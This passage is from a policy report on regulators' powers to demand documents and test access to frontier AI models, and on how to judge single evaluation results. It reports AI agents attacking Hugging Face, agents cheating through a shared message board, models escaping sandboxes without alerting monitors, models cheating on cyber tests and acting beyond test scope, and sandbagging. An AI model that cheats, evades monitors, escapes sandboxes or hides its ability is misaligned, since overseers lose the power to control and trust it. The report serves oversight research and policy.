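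The Commission also needs people who can use this access. According to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a campaigning think tank, which found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. The report recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An evaluation that uses the weights, the hosting infrastructure and the developer's engineering tools could occupy a good part of the current team.

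### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in the week of 24 August 2026, probably on Monday 24 August. That date appears in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, and in Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but that cannot be right, because Virkkunen had already told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers "this week", in an interview published on 26 August as *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen published the following weekend.

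Reports differ on how many companies received questions about copyright. Euractiv and Mondaq both put the number at more than 30. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave more than 30 as the total for two subjects. That fits the breakdown Virkkunen gave in October, which TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports as about ten companies on safety and about 20 on copyright. The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

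At first the Commission did not name the companies that received requests. Regnier said that these were simple requests and that dialogue with all the companies was continuing, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Virkkunen later confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Some developers received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months, so the lack of a request doesn't mean the AI Office was uninterested.

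The safety requests had three subjects:

- **Security.** The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, adds that it also asked about the environments in which models run and whether they can break out.
- **External evaluation.** It asked how much access outside evaluators get and what developers do with their recommendations.
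- **Monitoring.** It asked how developers watch the use of a model after release.

The Commission enclosed guidance on how to do an external evaluation, which should make the answers easier to compare. The copyright requests went to the developers without a published training-data summary and to some others that had not responded to informal questions.

Each request was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading given how much the AI Office asked. The title is also legally confusing. According to Mondaq, a company that receives a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system doesn't have to answer, and risks a fine only if its reply is incorrect or misleading. Article 91 makes no such exception for models, and under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring any request. In practice, the Commission seems willing to give developers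 a second chance. Euractiv reports that it can send a new request if the first goes unanswered, and that a company faces a fine if it ignores that one too.

The AI Office began to analyse the companies' replies. On Friday 6 November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the summer's incidents, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

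Virkkunen's reasons for the second round show that a regulator may know little even when developers obey the reporting rules. Both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. OpenAI, for example, was slow to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. This limits any power to demand documents, because a developer can hand over only what it has recorded. If a developer failed to notice an incident, the Commission would need access to the logs or the model, and someone with the time to search them.

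The replies to the second round arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. More than three months after the first requests, they had not led to a fine or an announced evaluation of a model.

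Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. Uuk reports on an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urge EU leaders to follow the requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and call for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The second point is stronger, because a faster procedure wouldn't help much if the Commission still had to take developers' answers on trust.

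Developers' representatives have described a change of tone more than a conflict. Mätzler calls the AI Office's approach before August "very cooperative" and takes the requests to mean that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

### Whether the powers cover models in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a legal argument against giving the Commission what it wants. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the summer's incidents happened during tests. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority.

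A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a different reading. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face. Another route, suggested by Bloomberg's sources, is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. Article 55 gives this some support because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use.

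The official's reading would leave a gap even if the courts accepted it. The Commission could ask about the attack on Hugging Face, but if OpenAI's agents had never left the company's network, it perhaps could not ask about the message board on which they helped one another cheat. A regulator would want to know about the message board before an attack, not only afterwards. The argument from Article 55 would cover both the attack and the message board, so it is more useful to the Commission, but a developer could reply that it leaves the research exemption with no practical effect. No court has ruled on the question.

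### What California and New York receive

American state laws list what every large developer must write and publish or submit. The state doesn't usually ask for evidence about a particular model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires these companies to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. Because these documents are public, the state learns no more from them than the public does. Developers may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must keep the complete versions for five years.

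The state receives two things directly, both through its Office of Emergency Services. The first is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models. This is valuable because outsiders know least about unreleased models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The Act doesn't give the office a right to the assessment itself.

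The second is a report of any "critical safety incident", due under section 22757.13 within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception case excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents injured nobody and were taking a test of hacking skill, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the company had to report the Hugging Face attack to California.

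Under section 22757.15, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue. Only the attorney general can bring the case. The attorney general can also subpoena records under general state law, which may be the most practical way for California to see the documents behind a summary. But the attorney general needs some reason to open an investigation before issuing a subpoena.

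New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office may matter more than the deadline, because the department has long supervised banks and insurers, and a state office that knows the industry is better placed to spot a weak report. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's June 2025 bill would have allowed $10 million and $30 million.

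### Voluntary testing in the United States

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order but cannot oblige a private company to hand over a model unless a statute allows it, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

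The 2026 executive order on testing frontier models leaves participation voluntary. Testing continues under agreements between developers and CAISI, the federal testing centre, which signed the first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The developers' September pledge is not binding either. A developer can decline a test, limit it or leave the arrangement without breaking any law on AI.

Federal agencies do have compulsory powers for narrower purposes. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can order companies to file reports on their business practices. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about the effects of companion chatbots on children. The agency can obtain internal documents this way, but it focuses on unfair or deceptive business conduct. It cannot use these orders to run its own tests on an unreleased model.

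Testing by consent can reach models that legal powers may not. The federal centre has tested unreleased models, some with reduced safeguards, while the Commission may have to argue in court that its powers cover models still in testing. A developer that expects technical help from government testers also has a reason to involve them early and to explain things that officials would not think to ask about in a formal request. But the government knows least about the developers that don't take part, and it may need to test their models most.

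### The legal basis of testing in the United Kingdom

British testing also depends on developers' agreement. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute gives it the right to demand a model, a document or an explanation. Its access grew out of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where leading developers agreed that governments could help test their models before release. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made further safety commitments, including to consider outside assessments of their models where appropriate. The institute has since signed memoranda of understanding with several developers, which set out how the parties intend to cooperate but are not legally binding.

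The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. The institute still works without such rules. It has hired specialists and built a reputation that makes developers want its advice, which probably gets it better access than a weak legal power would. But if a test went badly and the developer stopped cooperating, the institute would have no legal way to continue, and its staff know this when they decide how hard to press.

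Other British regulators can compel developers to provide information on the subjects they regulate. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can demand information about how a company processes personal data and inspect how it does so, backed by fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. It could use these powers to investigate whether a developer trained a model unlawfully on personal data, but not whether the model helps people build weapons.

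The table compares the powers that deal specifically with foundation models.

| Jurisdiction | Documents that authorities can demand or must receive | Can authorities test the model? | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Documentation required by the AI Act, plus anything else needed to assess compliance | Yes, on either of the two grounds in Article 92, with access that may include the weights | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
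| California | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents | No right to test under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 1 January 2027) | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | No right to test under the RAISE Act | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| United States, federal | Whatever developers agree to share | Only with the developer's consent | No penalty |
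| United Kingdom | Whatever developers agree to share | Only with the developer's consent | No penalty |

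## Choosing how much access a test needs

A regulator that can demand access to a model, or persuade a developer to grant it, still has to decide how much to ask for. With too little access, the regulator may miss the problem, while too much exposes the developer's secrets and wastes staff time. The right amount depends on what the regulator wants to find out. An official can check whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent by asking it, but needs the training data to check whether the developer trained the chatbot on that exact question.

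Casper, Kolt and colleagues made the original case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). As far as the public knew at the time, outside audits of the leading private models consisted mostly of sending prompts and reading the replies. They argued that such audits miss too much, and that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had. They distinguished black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access.

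### What testers can find with each kind of access

A tester with black-box access chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. This is enough to run benchmarks, red-team by hand or search automatically for prompts that get past the safeguards. But testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they can miss failures that other inputs would trigger. For example, they can miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Black-box testers also can't study the parts of a system separately. When a chatbot refuses a request, they often can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the answer. Asking the chatbot doesn't settle it, because the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached them.

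Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on the strengths of black-box tests. They argue that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it produces concrete evidence about the system, works with any system design and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues don't propose that auditors stop querying models, and documents about how a company trained its model can't replace observing how the model behaves.

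Grey-box access also lets a tester see some of the model's internals, often log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, but the log-probabilities could reveal the same risk in a single query. The risk of a dangerous long answer is harder to measure this way, because a model can word the same instructions in countless ways. The tester also sees only the internals that the developer exposes, and the problem may lie in the others.

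With white-box access, testers can see and change everything inside the model, including its activations, which are the numbers it computes while it works, and its gradients, which show how small changes would affect its output. Testers can use gradients to search directly for inputs that make the model fail. Some of these inputs look like gibberish, so a human red team would rarely think of them. Testers can also alter the activations directly, which may bring out a behaviour that no known prompt triggers. They can also fine-tune the model to remove its safety training, and researchers have removed almost all of it this way with a few harmful examples.

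White-box access also gives testers some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations in which this doesn't happen. If a white-box tester finds that nothing in the model's internals distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence, because the model can't adapt to a difference it doesn't represent. But the methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect, and a tester can miss information stored in an unexpected form. The weights also don't show whether the developer left bad results out of its report.

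Outside-the-box access gives a regulator material such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results. An auditor can use it to check whether test questions were in the training data, trace a bias to its source or look for signs that someone planted harmful examples. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Having the developer's code also saves time, because an auditor could otherwise spend weeks working out how to fine-tune a large model. But these records don't show how the model behaves, and the developer wrote most of them.

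Researchers define these labels differently. Brundage and colleagues count a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, as grey-box access. They class custom fine-tuning and "helpful-only" models, which developers train without the usual refusals, as outside-the-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts the chain of thought and helpful-only models under black-box access, and fine-tuning under grey- or white-box. A regulator that asks for "grey-box access" may therefore get something other than it expected, so it is safer to list the items it needs.

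### How much difference deeper access makes

Casper and colleagues mainly surveyed existing techniques. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the gains from each. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied each probe's access to the model's internals, number of queries and size.

One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, a common measure of fairness. The researchers used 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. For reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. A regulator that wants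 to measure discrimination should probably focus on getting more queries.

Another task was to catch a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Probes with access only to the model's final prediction stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they used. Full access to the internals raised the average to roughly 0.7, which is still too low to justify accusing a developer. These results matter to any regulator that tests a model over the developer's own connection.

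The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Most of the gain came from the layer nearest the output. With that one layer and 100 transcripts, probes averaged 0.92, slightly more than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 transcripts and no layers. With the layer and 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

These good scores were for the type of lie the probes were trained on, where the model had instructions to deceive. On other types, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access. Some probes did no better than guessing when a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one. More training data often made the probes slightly worse, perhaps because they had learned the details of one kind of lie. A regulator rarely knows in advance how a model might deceive, so I would give the lower figure more weight.

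The study is limited because two of its three tasks used very small models, a better-designed probe might do more with the same access, and the researchers didn't test access to weights or training data. For evidence on these, Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. A team with both the weights and the training data found it, while a team that could only send queries did not. The result doesn't show whether the weights, the data, or both helped.

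### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues say an evaluator needs information about the model and time to use it, as well as access to the model itself. They divide the information into training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures.

A shortage of time, information or model access can make the others less useful. An evaluator with only a week won't get through thousands of pages of internal test records. Access to log-probabilities can partly make up for a lack of time, because the evaluator needs fewer samples to get a precise result. But more information can't always make up for limited model access. Even with the full training dataset, a tester with only black-box access would find it very hard to detect a backdoor.

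From these parts, Charnock and colleagues build three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries to the model, to versions saved during training and to a helpful-only version; chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters |
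| Information | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), outline of training data, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Tool settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
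| Suggested use | Minor update or low systemic risk | Significant jump in capability | Step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |
| Matching standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation of the EU Code of Practice. The Code has signatories give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, and allows for the three standards in the table, but doesn't specify what access each one involves. The researchers published their levels six months after the Code and accept that others may read it differently. They also warn that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply.

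Some of the mapping rests on inference. Under the Code, signatories give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues reason that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the risks and costs are similar. That seems sensible, but a developer's lawyer could argue that the drafters would have included this requirement if they had intended it.

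Charnock and colleagues base AL2 largely on precedent and think it is clearly within developers' reach. Developers have at times let outsiders fine-tune their models or see log-probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters, with details of known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues placed AL3 beyond the state of the art because, in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. That may be changing, as *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in November to let Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, analyse its models' internals. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

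Defining "appropriate" access by current best practice ties the standard to what developers generally accept. If they all give evaluators little access, the standard stays low. A regulator can avoid this by asking how much access a particular question requires, regardless of what evaluators usually get.

### How long evaluators get

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually try basic prompts and existing benchmarks, but they have little time to design new tests or rerun those that failed. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. SecureBio had four business days with Astra in 2026, so tests before release don't seem to have become much longer.

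Evaluators have had longer periods of access when they worked inside the company. METR and Redwood's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack took six days. Their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system took 16 business days, from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 500 working days, compared with at most 32 for the pilot's two researchers. A regulator should therefore ask how many people did a test as well as how long it took.

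None of these projects was a pre-release check on a single model. Separating evaluations from releases may be an advantage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied four developers' internal models and their raw chains of thought, and METR designed the study to be repeated periodically. On such a schedule, no product launch has to wait for the evaluators to finish, although a developer could release a dangerous model between two rounds.

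### The case against deep access

Developers worry most that someone will steal the weights. Even grey-box access carries some risk, because evaluators can use log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's design. The usual safeguard is a restricted interface. The evaluator sends an instruction, such as a request to fine-tune the model or record certain activations, and the developer's servers carry it out without releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. Some results still contain enough information to reconstruct parts of the model, so someone has to decide which requests to refuse. If the developer decides alone, it can also refuse the requests most likely to embarrass it. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over refused requests.

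Evaluators can instead work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. In the OpenAI pilot, staff accompanied the two researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. On-site access protects the weights well and allows more flexible work than an interface, but it is expensive, and the developer can watch what the evaluators look for.

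A secure enclave, which is a sealed-off part of a computer, could let an evaluator run a test on a developer's model without either party seeing the other's material. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly, and it doesn't reveal the private data used. A developer could use one to prove that a model got a certain score on an agreed test without showing anyone the weights, but the proof can't show that the test was a good one. Neither tool is ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues report that both must become more efficient for large computations, and that enclaves still need all parties to be online at once.

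Trade secrets are harder to protect, because evaluators remember what they see. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that developers worry about evaluators taking information to rivals. Proposals under discussion include having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second rule would leave fewer evaluators available in a field that already has few specialists. Casper and colleagues point out that developers already run this risk with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire. Confidentiality agreements and limits on who sees what can reduce the risk further.

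Such limits can also hinder the work. Apollo may speak only to OpenAI staff on an approved list unless it involves the company, and none of the four organisations in OpenAI's programme can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to add people to the list. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. That last condition is worth copying because it shows readers where the evidence is limited. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) likewise want evaluators to be open about the access they had.

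Evaluators can also be careless. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 an attacker stole a key to its account for publicly available models, after a researcher's app silently stopped checking who was logging in. The damage was limited because the researcher had no access to sensitive material. METR also found that the attacker could have accessed some sensitive model output, but believes this didn't happen. The incident is a stronger argument for giving each evaluator only the access the job requires than for ruling out deep access.

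Finally, evaluations take up the developer's staff time and can delay a release. A single contact person and standard terms save some negotiation. Starting tests on versions saved during training also helps, but the model may change a lot in its last 20 business days, so evaluators should repeat the most important tests on the final version.

### Three cases

Suppose a developer wants to release what it calls a minor update, saying that it only improves the French of last spring's model. Under the Code, the developer can skip outside evaluation if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The regulator mainly needs to know whether the update really is minor, and AL1 should be enough to find out. Evaluators could run the same tests for dangerous capabilities on the old and new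 versions, with the filters off and all other settings identical, and read a description of what changed in training. They need no new tests, so the work should be quick. If the new version is clearly better at planning a cyberattack, the regulator should stop treating the update as minor.

If a new model solves most of the biology problems that its predecessor failed, the regulator should ask for AL2 from the start, with at least 20 business days. Evaluators would begin with the helpful-only version and then fine-tune it on relevant examples. A large improvement after a little fine-tuning would suggest that the first test underestimated the model, perhaps because it was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). If the results conflict, or the release depends on them, the regulator should add activations from AL3, through a restricted interface or at the developer's offices.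 Goyal and colleagues' results suggest starting with the layer nearest the output. But a probe that finds no deception should offer little reassurance, because the probes did so badly on unfamiliar lies.

The third developer has published a low score on a test of hacking skill, and a former employee says the company ran the test five times and reported the lowest result. The regulator can't check this from the weights, so it needs outside-the-box access to the logs, settings and transcripts of every run, which the AI Office could request under Article 91. The regulator should first tell the developer to preserve these records and the exact version of the model, since the Hugging Face investigators found the main model already deactivated. It should also speak to the staff who ran the tests, and the company should not choose which ones.

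Evaluators should then repeat some of the runs themselves. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. If the regulator suspects that the developer might swap in a different model, the evaluators would have to load the preserved weights themselves, on machines they can inspect, rather than rely on queries over the developer's connection.

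## Judging a single evaluation result without an agreed standard

Even when a regulator has good access, the evidence it receives is often one number in a document. Suppose a developer reports that its new model, a small one made to run on phones, failed in all 200 attempts to break into a simulated company network. The developer concludes that the model poses no serious cyber risk. An official has no agreed standard to check this against, but can judge how strong the evidence is by working through the questions below. They are in this order because a bad answer to an early question can make the rest irrelevant. For example, a test's margin of error doesn't matter if the test measured the wrong thing.

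### What claim does the result support?

The developer has observed that the model failed certain tasks. The claim that it can't break into company networks goes further, because real networks differ from the simulated one. The claim that it poses "no serious cyber risk" goes further still, because the risk also depends on who attacks, how good the defences are and what other tools the attackers have. The official should write down exactly what the developer claims, then ask which result would have made the developer withdraw the claim.

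A good report includes the answer to this question and shows that the testers settled it before they started. Researchers call this preregistration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice to approve the planned experiments before work on the model begins.

It is a warning sign if a report calls a score low without saying what score would have been high. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, makes this complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's report on its newest models. In one biology exercise, graders had never given a team's plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached the next risk threshold, but wanted to know what higher score would have meant that it had.

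The official should also check which runs a percentage is based on. UK AISI tested whether models could get out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, without alerting a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, the model escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time (45% of the remaining 36%). The 45% is the better guide to what the model can do when it tries.

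### Does the test measure what the claim is about?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A real intruder has to find a way into a network, avoid notice and adapt when defenders react. If the developer's tasks were 20 puzzles, each with one planted flaw, they may have measured only skill at solving puzzles.

A good answer defines the ability precisely, says what the test leaves out, gives reasons for thinking that the tasks resemble the real activity, and provides something to compare the score with. For example, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) notes that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of the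 six tests and possibly level on the other three. This comparison was also flawed, because the experts had taken a harder version of one test than the model had.

The form of the questions can also hide a change in ability. OpenAI's report on o3 included results from a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When the test's makers, SecureBio, asked both models to find all the correct answers to each question, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably become saturated, meaning that it no longer separated strong models. An official who read only OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

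A high score may also reflect cheating. Every frontier model in a UK AISI study of cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In one case, a setup mistake made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. UK AISI relied on an automated monitor to find cheating, so it may have missed other attempts. Evaluators should therefore report who checked the transcripts and how they treated passes that involved cheating. If an AI model did the grading, they should also report how often its grades matched those of human graders on a sample.

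An official should be suspicious of a result that has an impressive name, such as "cyber risk score", but comes with no example of a task. Officials should also check closely any test that a machine can grade easily. The International Network warns that automation can lead testers to measure what is easy to score rather than what they want to know.

### Which version did the testers use, and with which safeguards?

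If the phone model had its filters on, the 200 failures may show only that the filters stopped 200 attempts. This is useful evidence about the product in ordinary use, but weak evidence about what happens after someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that some developers report only results with the safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it may turn out to be.

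Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) shows how to state these conditions. In nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI test of hacking skill, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic names the model and explains that UK AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and that the cyber safeguards used in general-release models were off. A reader can therefore tell that the result doesn't describe what an ordinary customer would see. UK AISI has since stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cyber tests, so comparing this figure with a newer one requires checking whether internet access was on.

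Two companies can also run the same model on their servers and get different results. One may limit how much text the model can handle at once, or compress it to save money. The International Network advises testers to try a few questions first and investigate if the scores differ a lot from published ones. The evaluation report should give the exact model version, who ran it and which safeguards were on. If it gives only a brand name, or describes tests on an early version without listing what changed before release, the official can't tell whether the result applies to the model on sale.

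### How hard did the testers try?

Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance they can from a model. They can rewrite the prompts, supply better tools, allow longer reasoning or more attempts, or fine-tune the model. The developer's 200 failures mean much less if the testers used one standard prompt and stopped the model after five minutes. The International Network cites UK AISI evidence that models succeed at more cyber tasks with a larger computing budget.

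A good report lists the computing budget and the settings that the testers tried, including those they dropped. Ideally, it also shows whether more effort was still raising the score when they stopped. If it was, the final score shows only what the testers reached before time or money ran out. If the score had levelled off, they had probably come closer to the model's limit, at least with those methods.

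Testers can also fit their prompts too closely to the final questions. If they keep adjusting the prompts until the model does well on those questions, the score will overstate what the model can do on new ones. To avoid this, the International Network suggests using roughly 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest unseen. With only 20 tasks, that leaves four to six for the final result. Because such fitting raises scores, it gives little reason to doubt the phone model's zero.

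The official should also look at refusals. A refusal is scored as a failure, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. If a report counts refusals as failures and doesn't give their number, the score may reflect the model's willingness to do the tasks rather than its ability.

### Did the model see the test during training?

Contamination can distort a score a lot. If 30 of a test's 100 questions were in the training data, a model might answer all 30 correctly from memory and get 40% of the other 70 right. It would then score 58%, although its score on unfamiliar questions would be 40%.

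A good report describes how the developer searched the training data for test questions and compares the score on a public test with the score on new or private questions. A much lower score on the new questions suggests contamination if they are equally hard. Any test that was online before the model's knowledge cutoff may also have been in its training data. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, that cutoff is March 2026, as Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. A search for exact copies isn't enough, because training on questions in the same format can also raise a model's score.

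How contamination affects a regulator's conclusion depends on the kind of test. It makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, but safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests. In the phone model example, training on the tasks could only have helped the model break in, so contamination is no reason to doubt the result.

### How uncertain is the number?

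The model failed 200 times out of 200, but its true success rate could still be above zero. Statisticians ask how high the rate could be before such a run of failures becomes implausible. If *n* independent trials produce no success, the 95% upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all 200 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 1.5%. A model with that success rate would have only about a 5% chance of failing 200 times in a row. When there are no successes, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound and is easier to work out by hand.

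Now suppose a footnote says the 200 attempts were ten repeats of 20 tasks. If the model does much the same thing each time it gets a task, the repeats add almost no information, so the developer effectively has 20 trials and the upper bound rises to nearly 14%. The right upper bound is probably between 1.5% and 14%, and results for each task would help the official narrow it down. Both calculations also assume that the tasks are a fair sample of the networks the regulator cares about, and the official can't check that assumption by calculation.

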